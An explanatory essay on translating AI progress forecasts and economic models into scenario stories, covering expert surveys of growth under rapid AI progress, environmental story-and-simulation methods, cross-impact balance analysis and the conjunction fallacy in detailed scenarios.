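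| Software | Does half of the freelance jobs that take an expert a day | Does almost all of those that take five days | Outperforms all freelance software engineers |
| Business | Tops up an online grocery order | Manages complex business roles | Runs companies as well as a competent CEO |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory in the world |

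An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people can. The instructions also explained that the descriptions covered what AI could do, and that regulation or practical difficulties might delay its use.

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance of being the closest match, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. A quarter of them put rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. The superforecasters' average for rapid progress was 13% and the public's was 18%.

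### The growth and jobs they expected

Without assuming a particular scenario, the median economist expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both 2025–29 and 2045–49. Karger and colleagues then asked for forecasts that assumed each scenario in turn. The table gives the median answers for the rapid-progress scenario, with the company staff and policy researchers combined as "AI experts". The ranges in brackets run from the median low forecast to the median high forecast. Respondents thought there was a 10% chance that the true figure would be below their low forecast and a 10% chance that it would be above their high one.

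| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth in 2025–29 if rapid | Growth in 2045–49 if rapid | Labour force participation in 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 54.6% |
| Public | 59% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) | 57.7% |

The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth figure covers the five years up to January 2030, before that AI has to exist. The second covers a period that begins 14 years after it arrives. Nobody forecast growth for the years in between, when most of the plot of a takeoff story would happen. The two figures are consistent with output increasing tenfold in the 2030s and later growing by 3.5% a year.

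The economists' other answers make it very unlikely that they had such a boom in mind. With rapid progress, they expected the median household to earn $100,000 in 2050, adjusted for inflation, which is only 24% more than in 2023. They expected labour's share of output to fall from about 55% to 45%, so workers would still receive a large part of any tenfold gain.

The forecasts vary more within the groups than between them. The economists' and AI experts' median growth forecasts for 2045–49 are less than two percentage points apart, while the economists' range covers six. At 1% growth an economy doubles in 70 years, and at 7% in ten. The economists' forecasts for participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, ranged from 45.5% to 61%, compared with an actual rate of 62.6% in January 2025. At 61%, a story about work in 2050 could look much like one set today, while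 at 45.5% most adults would neither have a job nor be looking for one.

The job forecasts also show that different rates of participation and unemployment can leave almost the same share of adults in work. With rapid progress, the economists expected participation of 59.1% and unemployment of 6% at the start of 2030, which leaves about 56% of adults in work. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, unemployment reaches 11.9%, which would leave 55% in work if participation stayed at 62.6%. Many of the adults without work in the economists' forecast have stopped looking, partly because the population is ageing, while more of them are still applying for jobs in the extreme scenario. A writer could show the first with a retired couple and the second with a crowded job centre.

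In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all paralegals and clerical workers, yet the economists expected the white-collar share of the labour force to stay at 20–21% until 2050. These seem to conflict partly because the survey's "occupations" are really industries, so a cleaner employed by a bank counts as white-collar. But the economists probably also expected people to keep jobs that AI could do. That depends on how employers and customers behave, which the scenario description doesn't specify.

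### The same capabilities in a takeoff model

In GATE, growth passes 30% a year once 50% to 70% of tasks are automated. AI that outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks would count as well over half of all tasks automated, but the median economist surveyed expected growth of 3.5% a year with AI this capable. GATE covers the world and the survey covers only the United States, but that can't explain much of a gap this large. Over 20 years, an economy growing by 3.5% a year doubles, while one growing by 30% a year becomes about 190 times larger.

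The early figures are easier to compare fairly. Over the five years the survey asked about, growth averages about 8% in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario and about 3.7% in their middle one. The AI experts' forecast for rapid progress was also about 3.7%, and the economists' was slightly lower. In the middle scenario, AI affects only 30% of tasks and does 12% of all work, and there are no capable robots. The economists therefore expected slightly less growth than in the middle scenario, even though the AI described to them was far more powerful.

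The reason the economists gave most often was slow adoption: electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and, if AI progress is rapid, possible social unrest. But slow adoption may not be the whole explanation. With rapid progress, the median economist expected AI to assist with 24% of working hours by the start of 2030, up from about 3% in late 2024. Assisting with an hour of work is much less than doing it, but 24% is still a large share to reach in five years. The economists seem to have expected modest gains from AI even where people use it.

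Modellers don't always believe their own models either. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, as saying that he doesn't personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years. A story based on Erdil's own forecast would therefore be set in a very different economy from one based on his model.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

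The economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from economist Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to GATE's 30. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, Acemoglu's and GATE's growth forecasts would largely agree if they assumed the same AI capabilities.

The arithmetic behind the forecasts partly supports this. Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect 20% of tasks, that automation will pay for 23% of those within ten years, and that it will cut labour costs by 27% where it does. The rough formula used earlier for the extreme scenario then gives

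gain = 0.6 × (0.20 × 0.23) × 0.27 ≈ 0.7%

For the extreme scenario, the same formula gave 14%. The two forecasts use the same basic economics but different inputs. However, one of Acemoglu's inputs, the 23%, is a judgement about what is profitable for firms. If firms automated every task AI could affect, the gain would be more than four times as large, even if AI did not improve. So part of the apparent disagreement about AI is about economics.

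Karger and colleagues tested the claim directly. They divided the total variation in the economists' forecasts into four parts:

| Source of variation | Growth in 2025–29 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 79% | 57% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16% | 40% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% | 4% |
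| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In the growth forecasts, disagreement about AI's effects was about 50 times as large as disagreement about AI's progress. The simpler figures show why. The median forecast was 2.0% with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress, a difference of 1.3 points. If two economists accept both medians but put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% and 20%, with slow progress otherwise, their overall growth forecasts differ by only 0.17 points. But when all the economists assumed rapid progress, a quarter of them forecast growth of 2.9% or less and a quarter forecast 4.5% or more.

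This counts strongly against Cunningham's claim as a description of these economists. It is weaker evidence about the dispute between economists and AI researchers, because the table covers only economists. Comparing the two groups gives a little more evidence. The AI experts and the economists gave moderate or rapid progress almost the same chance, but the AI experts expected much more growth from rapid progress in the 2040s. Another hint comes from LEAP, the institute's regular expert panel, whose members gave rapid progress a higher chance in February 2026 than the study's respondents had, but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

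The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so it covers both AI that is slightly better than people at most things and superintelligence. Two people can both assume "rapid progress" and still disagree mainly about how capable the AI is. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their sample may leave out the people in the industry with the most extreme expectations. Cunningham could therefore still be right about economists and *AI 2027*. But the economists' answers show that they would still disagree about growth even if they agreed that AI would beat people at most tasks.

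### Eight tasks and a growth model

The economists had to turn the descriptions into growth figures themselves. Korinek and colleagues gave that job to their model. In August 2026 they surveyed 10,980 American adults through the polling company Morning Consult, asking when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. Figures for four of the tasks show the range of difficulty:

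| Task | AI can already do it | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write routine business emails and documents | 53% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| Build and maintain a working software product | 24% | 38% | 58% | 27% |
| Run a small online business with no employees | 19% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 22% | 39% | 40% |

The other four were bookkeeping, preparing a tax return, negotiating a routine contract, and carrying out a scientific study good enough to publish.

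The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight by 2030. Korinek and colleagues turned that count into the share of all work that AI could affect. They assumed that all eight tasks together would stand for 95% of cognitive work, which is 62% of the total:

6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 ≈ 0.44

Four more questions supplied the other inputs. The median respondent expected people to use AI for 40% of what it can do, and expected AI to cut the time a suitable task takes by a third. On the survey's scale, about half of AI's work would count as automation and the rest as help for workers. Someone who lost a job to AI would need about eight months to find one in a new occupation.

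Korinek and colleagues then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The median results for the start of 2030 were growth of 5.3% a year, GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, and unemployment of 4.6%. For the middle half of respondents, growth ranged from 3% to 10%. The model was the same for everyone, so this spread comes entirely from different expectations about what AI can do, how people will use it and how quickly displaced workers will find jobs.

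The conversion depends on some debatable choices. Each task counts for an eighth, so someone who adds Nobel-level discoveries to the list raises AI's share of work by as much as someone who adds bookkeeping, even though far more people do bookkeeping. The question about time saved is about tasks that suit "today's AI", but the model uses the answer for 2030. If AI improves by then, the estimated gain will be too small.

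The choice of question can matter even more. Answers about the six tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71% of cognitive work by 2030, but when the survey asked people in cognitive occupations about their own working hours, the median answer was 27%. If the other median answers stay the same, the rough formula gives a productivity gain of 4.6% from the first figure and 1.8% from the second. People may underrate AI's ability to do their own jobs, or they may know about parts of the job that no task list includes. In either case, a scene about "an accountant" will probably suggest more automation to other readers than to accountants.

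The two surveys also allow a rough comparison between asking people for a growth figure and calculating one from answers about tasks. The members of the public in Karger and colleagues' study forecast average growth of 2.4% for 2025–29, while the answers about tasks imply about 3.7%. The surveys had different respondents and took place several months apart, and AI improved in the meantime. Still, people asked about growth seem to give a number close to the ones they are used to, even when their beliefs about AI would imply a higher one.

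### How well respondents pictured the world described

Karger and colleagues' survey showed charts of past growth beside the questions, which the researchers suspect may have kept the forecasts too close to history. An economist who looks at decades of growth between 0% and 5% may find it hard to enter 15%, whatever robots can do in the scenario described.

Some respondents also changed the scenario they were given, usually by imagining faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. By the weak-links argument, that change alone would lower growth considerably. Part of the gap between the survey and the takeoff models may therefore come from economists who doubted the robots and forecast growth without them.

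The instructions allowed respondents to assume slow adoption, so someone who pictured brilliant AI that hospitals weren't permitted to use had still understood the question. But the growth figure then depends on an assumption about hospitals that readers can't see. If a writer uses the 3.5% in a story where everyone uses the AI at once, the story contradicts the assumption behind the figure.

The wording of the probability questions also caused problems. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report that its regular panel gave rapid progress a 23% chance. The experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. Someone could predict that and still be almost certain that the panel as a whole would choose another scenario. The economists' 14% is the chance that a panel of experts would pick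 rapid progress as the best of three descriptions, which could happen even if parts of that description didn't come true.

Estimates of very small probabilities depend even more on wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes an earlier study in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given the odds of events such as a lightning strike as examples, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

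The possibility of extinction also distorted answers to some of the economic questions. Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter 0% for the wealth share of the richest tenth if they thought humans would have died out, so a forecast of extinction would have lowered the average for inequality. The researchers report medians, which are less sensitive to a few such answers, but readers can't tell from a median whether anyone gave them.

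The economists who answered may not be typical. The researchers invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and only about 3% completed the survey. Of the 69 economists in the final sample, just two came from the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. Weighting the answers by experience and region changed the results little, but it can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among those who answered. The answers are at least nine months old and predate METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Economists would probably give rapid progress more than a 14% chance today, but LEAP's results suggest that their growth forecasts might hardly change.

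## Studies of scenario translation in other fields and of how detail affects judgement

Environmental researchers have combined stories with computer models for decades. Usually a panel first writes a story about, say, the world's water supply, and modellers then calculate what it implies, whereas writers of AI scenarios start with a model's outputs and turn them into a story. The environmental research shows where translations between stories and models go wrong and how to make them easier to check. Psychologists have studied how adding details to a story can make it more convincing while making it less likely to come true.

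### From story to simulation

The environmental scientist Joseph Alcamo, in *Scenarios as tools for international environmental assessments* (2001), set out the best-known method, "story and simulation", in ten steps:

1. The organisers set up a scenario team to run the project and a scenario panel to supply the ideas.
2. The team proposes goals and an outline.
3. The panel revises them and writes a rough first draft of the storylines.
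4. The team turns the draft into numbers for the driving forces, such as population growth.
5. Modellers use those numbers to calculate indicators, such as water use.
6. The modellers report their results to the panel, which revises the storylines.
7. Everyone repeats steps 4 to 6 until the stories and numbers are acceptable.
8. The organisers send the draft out for general review.
9. The team and panel revise it again.
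10. They publish the scenarios.

The sample timetable for an international project lasts three years.

*The SAS Approach* (Alcamo, 2008) describes how a 17-member panel developed the World Water Vision, a set of scenarios for 2025. Some members wanted stories the public could follow, while others wanted the figures engineers would expect, so the panel produced both. In the business-as-usual storyline, irrigated land expands by only 5% to 10% between 1995 and 2025, partly because of "vigorous protests" against large dams. The models helped the panel check whether its assumptions about population and the economy were consistent with the water use described in the storylines.

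Alcamo names two weaknesses, the conversion problem and the reproducibility problem. The conversion problem is that somebody has to turn the storyline's words into numbers, such as how many dams "vigorous protests" would stop. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) says that such estimates are often subjective. The reproducibility problem is that panel members leave most of the assumptions behind a storyline unstated, so a second panel with the same instructions could write a different story.

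Both problems remain when a writer starts with the model, and conversion gets harder. To convert "vigorous protests", a modeller has to choose one number from a range, but a writer converting a research speedup of 1.5 has to choose among events that may have nothing in common, such as a product launch and a spy scandal.

It is still useful to work back from the story to the model. A writer can show a finished scene to several people who haven't seen the model and ask what speedup it suggests. If the scene is meant to illustrate a speedup of 1.5 but most of them guess 5, it needs rewriting. When an event in the story changes the model's inputs, as a limit on training runs would, the writer also has to add it to the model. Energy researchers often recommend repeating the cycle but rarely do it, and it's probably even less attractive to a writer who has to redo several chapters each time.

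Kok, Bärlund and colleagues (2015), in *European participatory scenario development*, tried to improve the conversion of stories into model inputs by having stakeholders estimate model parameters directly, so that modellers had less to guess. The same idea would help an AI scenario. A writer who invents a protest against data centres could say how much it delays their construction, and a modeller could then calculate the effect on the AI lab.

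But reversing the method removes one of its main benefits, which is using the model to check a story the panel has already written. A story based on a model's curve will usually match that curve even if the curve is wrong, so testing the story requires a different model.

### One storyline and six models

Trutnevyte, Barton and colleagues (2014), in *Linking a storyline with multiple models*, ran such a test on "Central Co-ordination", a detailed storyline about Britain's power system up to 2050. They used six power system models and two appraisal techniques. They first translated the storyline into a common set of assumptions, so that all the models worked from the same interpretation. They also mapped the period, area and subject that each model covered best.

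Many of the storyline's targets conflicted with the results. It overestimated the contribution of demand cuts and marine renewables, such as wave and tidal power, and wrongly treated carbon capture as irreplaceable. It underestimated how hard it would be to match supply with demand, how much backup capacity Britain would need, and how large a part nuclear power and cables to Europe would play.

Several of the underestimates concern what happens when supply falls short. A story about targets and government decisions can easily leave out such shortages, because nobody in it has to supply electricity during a windless week. The comparison covers only one storyline, which Trutnevyte and colleagues still valued for what it conveyed about governance and the main actors' choices. A conflict with a model doesn't prove that the story is wrong about the future, but these conflicts do show which targets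 need a better explanation.

A writer could test an AI scenario in the same way, checking a chapter set in 2029 against the AI Futures Model for the lab, Korinek and colleagues' model for employment, and a model of the electricity grid for the data centres. A lab that doubles its computing power every six months may be consistent with the AI Futures Model but need more electricity than is available in the grid model. The AI Futures Model takes computing power as an input, so a writer who used it alone would miss the shortage.

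### Making a translation repeatable

The simplest remedy for the conversion problem is to write the conversions down before writing the scenes. Here is an invented table for unemployment in the United States:

| Unemployment | What the story may report |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Most people who lose a job soon find another |
| 5–8% | Many families know someone who can't find work |
| 8–10% | Jobs are about as scarce as after the 2008 financial crisis |
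| Above 10% | Jobs are scarcer than after the crisis |

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, unemployment is 11.9% at the start of 2030, which belongs in the bottom row of the table. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected 6% by then if AI progressed rapidly, which belongs in the second row. Two writers using this table would describe the same job market, and a reader could work back from the description to a range of numbers. The writers would still have to invent the family and the job it lost.

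Cross-impact balance analysis checks whether a story's assumptions support one another. Experts list the main factors and give each one several possible states. They then score, usually from −3 to +3, how strongly each state promotes or hinders the states of the other factors. A combination of states is consistent if every factor is in the state that the others favour most.

Suppose a story depends on whether the leading lab has a long lead, whether it keeps its best model secret, and whether the government takes control. The scores below are invented. In each column, a positive total favours the outcome in the heading and a negative total favours its opposite.

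| If this is true | Long lead | Secret model | Government control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead is long | | +2 | +2 |
| The lead is short | | −2 | −2 |
| The model is secret | +1 | | −1 |
| The model is public | −1 | | +1 |
| The government is in control | +2 | +3 | |
| The government stays out | 0 | 0 | |

In one possible story, the lead is long, the model is secret and the government stays out. The total for a long lead is 1 + 0 = 1, and the total for secrecy is 2 + 0 = 2, so both fit. The total for government control is 2 − 1 = 1, which favours control and so contradicts the story. If the government takes over, the three totals become 3, 5 and 1, and all three fit. Of the eight possible combinations, the only other consistent one has a short lead, a public model and a government that stays out.

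An inconsistent combination can still make a good opening. The pressure on the government builds until it acts, and the story moves from an unstable situation to a stable one. The inconsistency is a fault only if the story leaves everything unchanged for years without explaining why.

The result also depends on the scores. If a long lead had no effect on government control, the total for control would fall from 1 to −1, making it consistent for the government to stay out but not to take over. The method still requires judgement, but it puts each judgement in a cell where a reader can find and dispute it. It also makes a writer who changes one assumption reconsider the others. The *AI 2027* team came to doubt OpenBrain's long lead before publication, and with these scores a short lead would also count against secrecy and a government takeover.

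Real studies need a computer, because 13 factors with three states each give about 1.6 million combinations. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied the method to the emissions scenarios that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, published in 2000. The scenarios rest on four storylines, ranging from a world of rapid growth and new technology to one that favours local solutions. The storylines varied widely in consistency, and the set had too few futures in which development relies heavily on carbon.

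Schweizer's *2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* gives more detail from an earlier version of the analysis. The IPCC had presented its scenarios as equally plausible, but some described self-reinforcing trends and others described unstable transitions. Some very carbon-intensive futures were perfectly consistent, and they remained highly consistent when Schweizer changed the scores. The futures with the lowest emissions became much more consistent when environmental policy had a stronger influence on the energy system, so readers could see that these futures depended on effective policy.

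A consistent scenario can still be unlikely, however, as a world war might be even if it fits perfectly with the alliances and arms races around it. The people who fill in the table also bring their own views of how the world works, which the neat scores can hide. Schweizer notes that global emissions had recently been following the highest rates the IPCC considered, which gives the finding about carbon-intensive futures some support from outside the table.

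Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, recommends the method for later climate scenarios, but alongside techniques that ensure variety. The most consistent combinations may differ only in minor ways, so a writer who picked the top three could end up with three versions of the same story.

### Narratives from language models

Researchers have begun to automate parts of this work. *Polyscene* (2026) describes four approaches: selecting combinations of assumptions by their consistency, speeding up the modelling, using planning software, and having language models draft the scenarios.

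*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) extends cross-impact balance analysis to produce sequences of events. It runs many random simulations from 2025 to 2050, with added terms for uncertainty and shocks, instead of listing all the consistent combinations. Each run gives a linked series of situations, which is much closer to a plot than a single picture of 2050 is. If a language model supplies the simulated experts' scores, they need checking, because they may reflect what people often write about a subject more than how it works.

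A language model can also write the story after a simulation has finished. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) considers this a comparatively low-risk use because the simulation still produces the numbers, but warns that the narrative may include causes that aren't in the simulation or emphasize patterns that the statistics don't support. It proposes limiting the information the language model receives and checking the narrative's claims against the simulation's output.

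Suppose a language model receives the employment figures from Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario and writes that unemployment reached 11.9% because robots replaced warehouse workers. The figure is right, but the scenario has no rapid progress in robotics, and wages rise outside cognitive occupations. A reader who believed the invented cause and wanted to prevent the unemployment would focus on the wrong industry.

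The risk is therefore low for researchers who can see the simulation and higher for readers who see only the story. A writer could require the language model to label every sentence as read off, derived or invented, and to give the output or rule behind the first two. Someone would still have to check the labels, because the language model could invent a source for a cause it had made up.

### Why details make a story more convincing

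According to the conjunction rule of probability, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A)

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how often people break this rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

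Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. In July 1982 they asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference about events that might happen in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and the average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would suspend relations. The average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. (Both averages are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very high answers.)

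The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations. In the same way, a war over Taiwan may seem more likely in a story where China has just stolen an American AI model, even though the theft would also have to happen for the story to come true.

Critics have questioned what these experiments measure, since some people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by describing Linda as a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and 57% still chose the more detailed answer, compared with 85% with the original wording. The wording therefore probably explains some but not all of the effect.

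Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited* (1999) that people often understand "probable" to mean something like plausible or believable, and that asking for counts removes most conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman had already found that asking for counts reduced the error. When they asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked for the number out of 100 instead, 25% did. Barbara Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman later ran experiments together to settle the dispute, and found that counts didn't always prevent the error.

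Hertwig and Gigerenzer's objection makes the students look more sensible, but it doesn't help someone who reads a scenario as a forecast. Readers ask whether the story makes sense, rarely multiplying probabilities as they go, and may then treat the answer as a probability. But the experiments used items of only a sentence or two, so they can't show how large the effect would be in a story that takes hours to read.

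Detail can also help people correct an estimate that was too low. Perhaps the analysts who weren't told about Poland hadn't thought of enough ways for relations to break down, so their 0.14% was the less accurate estimate. A reader who had never considered the theft of an AI model could reasonably raise their estimate of a conflict between the United States and China after reading *AI 2027*. But they would be wrong to think a conflict that starts the way the story describes is more likely than a conflict from any cause.

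The loss of probability adds up quickly. If a story has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all of them are right is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. Most stories have many more than ten. The "Late 2026" chapter of *AI 2027* makes 19 claims, and if each had been independent and 80% likely, the chance of getting them all right would have been about 1.4%.

The details in a good story usually depend on one another, which can make the whole story much more likely. If the first of ten details is 80% likely and each of the other nine is 95% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 50% chance. But a story can never be more likely than its least likely detail, so this one can't have more than an 80% chance.

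A story can be unlikely as a whole and still be mostly right. With ten independent details at 80% each, a writer can expect to get eight right, and has a 68% chance of getting at least eight. A grader who counts correct details would therefore probably give the story a good mark, even though it has only about an 11% chance of happening exactly as written. Both assessments are fair, but someone choosing a policy needs to know how likely the few claims it depends on are, such as whether AI will automate coding by 2028. Writers can help by giving those claims their own probabilities.

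### Leaving out the surprises

Fewer details make a story more likely to be right but less useful. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail. Rare events make this difficult, because a story in which every month is plausible can be implausible as a whole.

With Lifland's 3% chance of a startling event each month, a writer who leaves it out is right about any single month 97% of the time. But the chance that 36 months in a row pass without one is

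0.97^36 ≈ 0.33

or about 33%. The chance of exactly one such event is 37%, and the chance of two or more is 29%. Leaving surprises out is the better bet only for stories shorter than 23 months, after which at least one becomes more likely than not.

The quiet story is still the most likely *single* story. If the only startling event happens in, say, month 14, the chance of that exact sequence is 0.03 × 0.97^35, or about 1%. The 36 stories of this kind, one for each month, together make up the 37%. A writer who includes a surprise therefore swaps a story with a 33% chance for one with a 1% chance, even though most real three-year periods would contain a surprise. The chance falls further once the writer decides what the surprise is.

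Lifland saw the same problem in how critics respond to scenarios. If a scenario includes something very strange, critics can point out, usually correctly, that this exact thing probably won't happen. But removing it without a replacement would make the story less like most of the futures it is supposed to represent.

Writers can also leave out surprises by considering them separately. Suppose the 3% consists of five kinds of event, such as a market crash or the death of a president, each with a 0.6% chance per month. Over three years, each kind has only about a 20% chance of happening. A writer who judges them one by one will reject all five, although at least one of them will probably happen.

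These figures assume that a surprise in one month doesn't change the chance of another in the next. But one surprise may lead to another, as when the theft of a model leads to cyberattacks. If surprises come in clusters but are just as common on average, more three-year periods will have none, and the rest will have more of them. In that case, a writer who includes one surprise should consider adding a second.

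A writer can avoid this problem by choosing the number of surprises first, for example by drawing it at random using the chances above, and then picking the months and events. Random simulations with shocks, like those in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, can do this for a whole set of pathways. A writer with time for three stories could put no surprises in the first, one in the second and two or more in the third, which roughly matches the calculated chances of 33%, 37% and 29%.
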